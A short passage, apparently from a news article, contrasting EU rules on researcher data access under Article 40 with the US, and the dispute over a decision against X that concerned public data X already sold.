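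The United States has no federal law comparable to Article 40. American researchers depend mostly on voluntary programmes, scraping and people who agree to share their data. They can also use the EU's right to public data if their project contributes to understanding risks in the EU. The Republicans who published the decision against X presented it as evidence of European censorship. Marsh and Seiling point out that the data-access part of the case concerned public data, which X was already selling to anyone for at least $5,000 a month.
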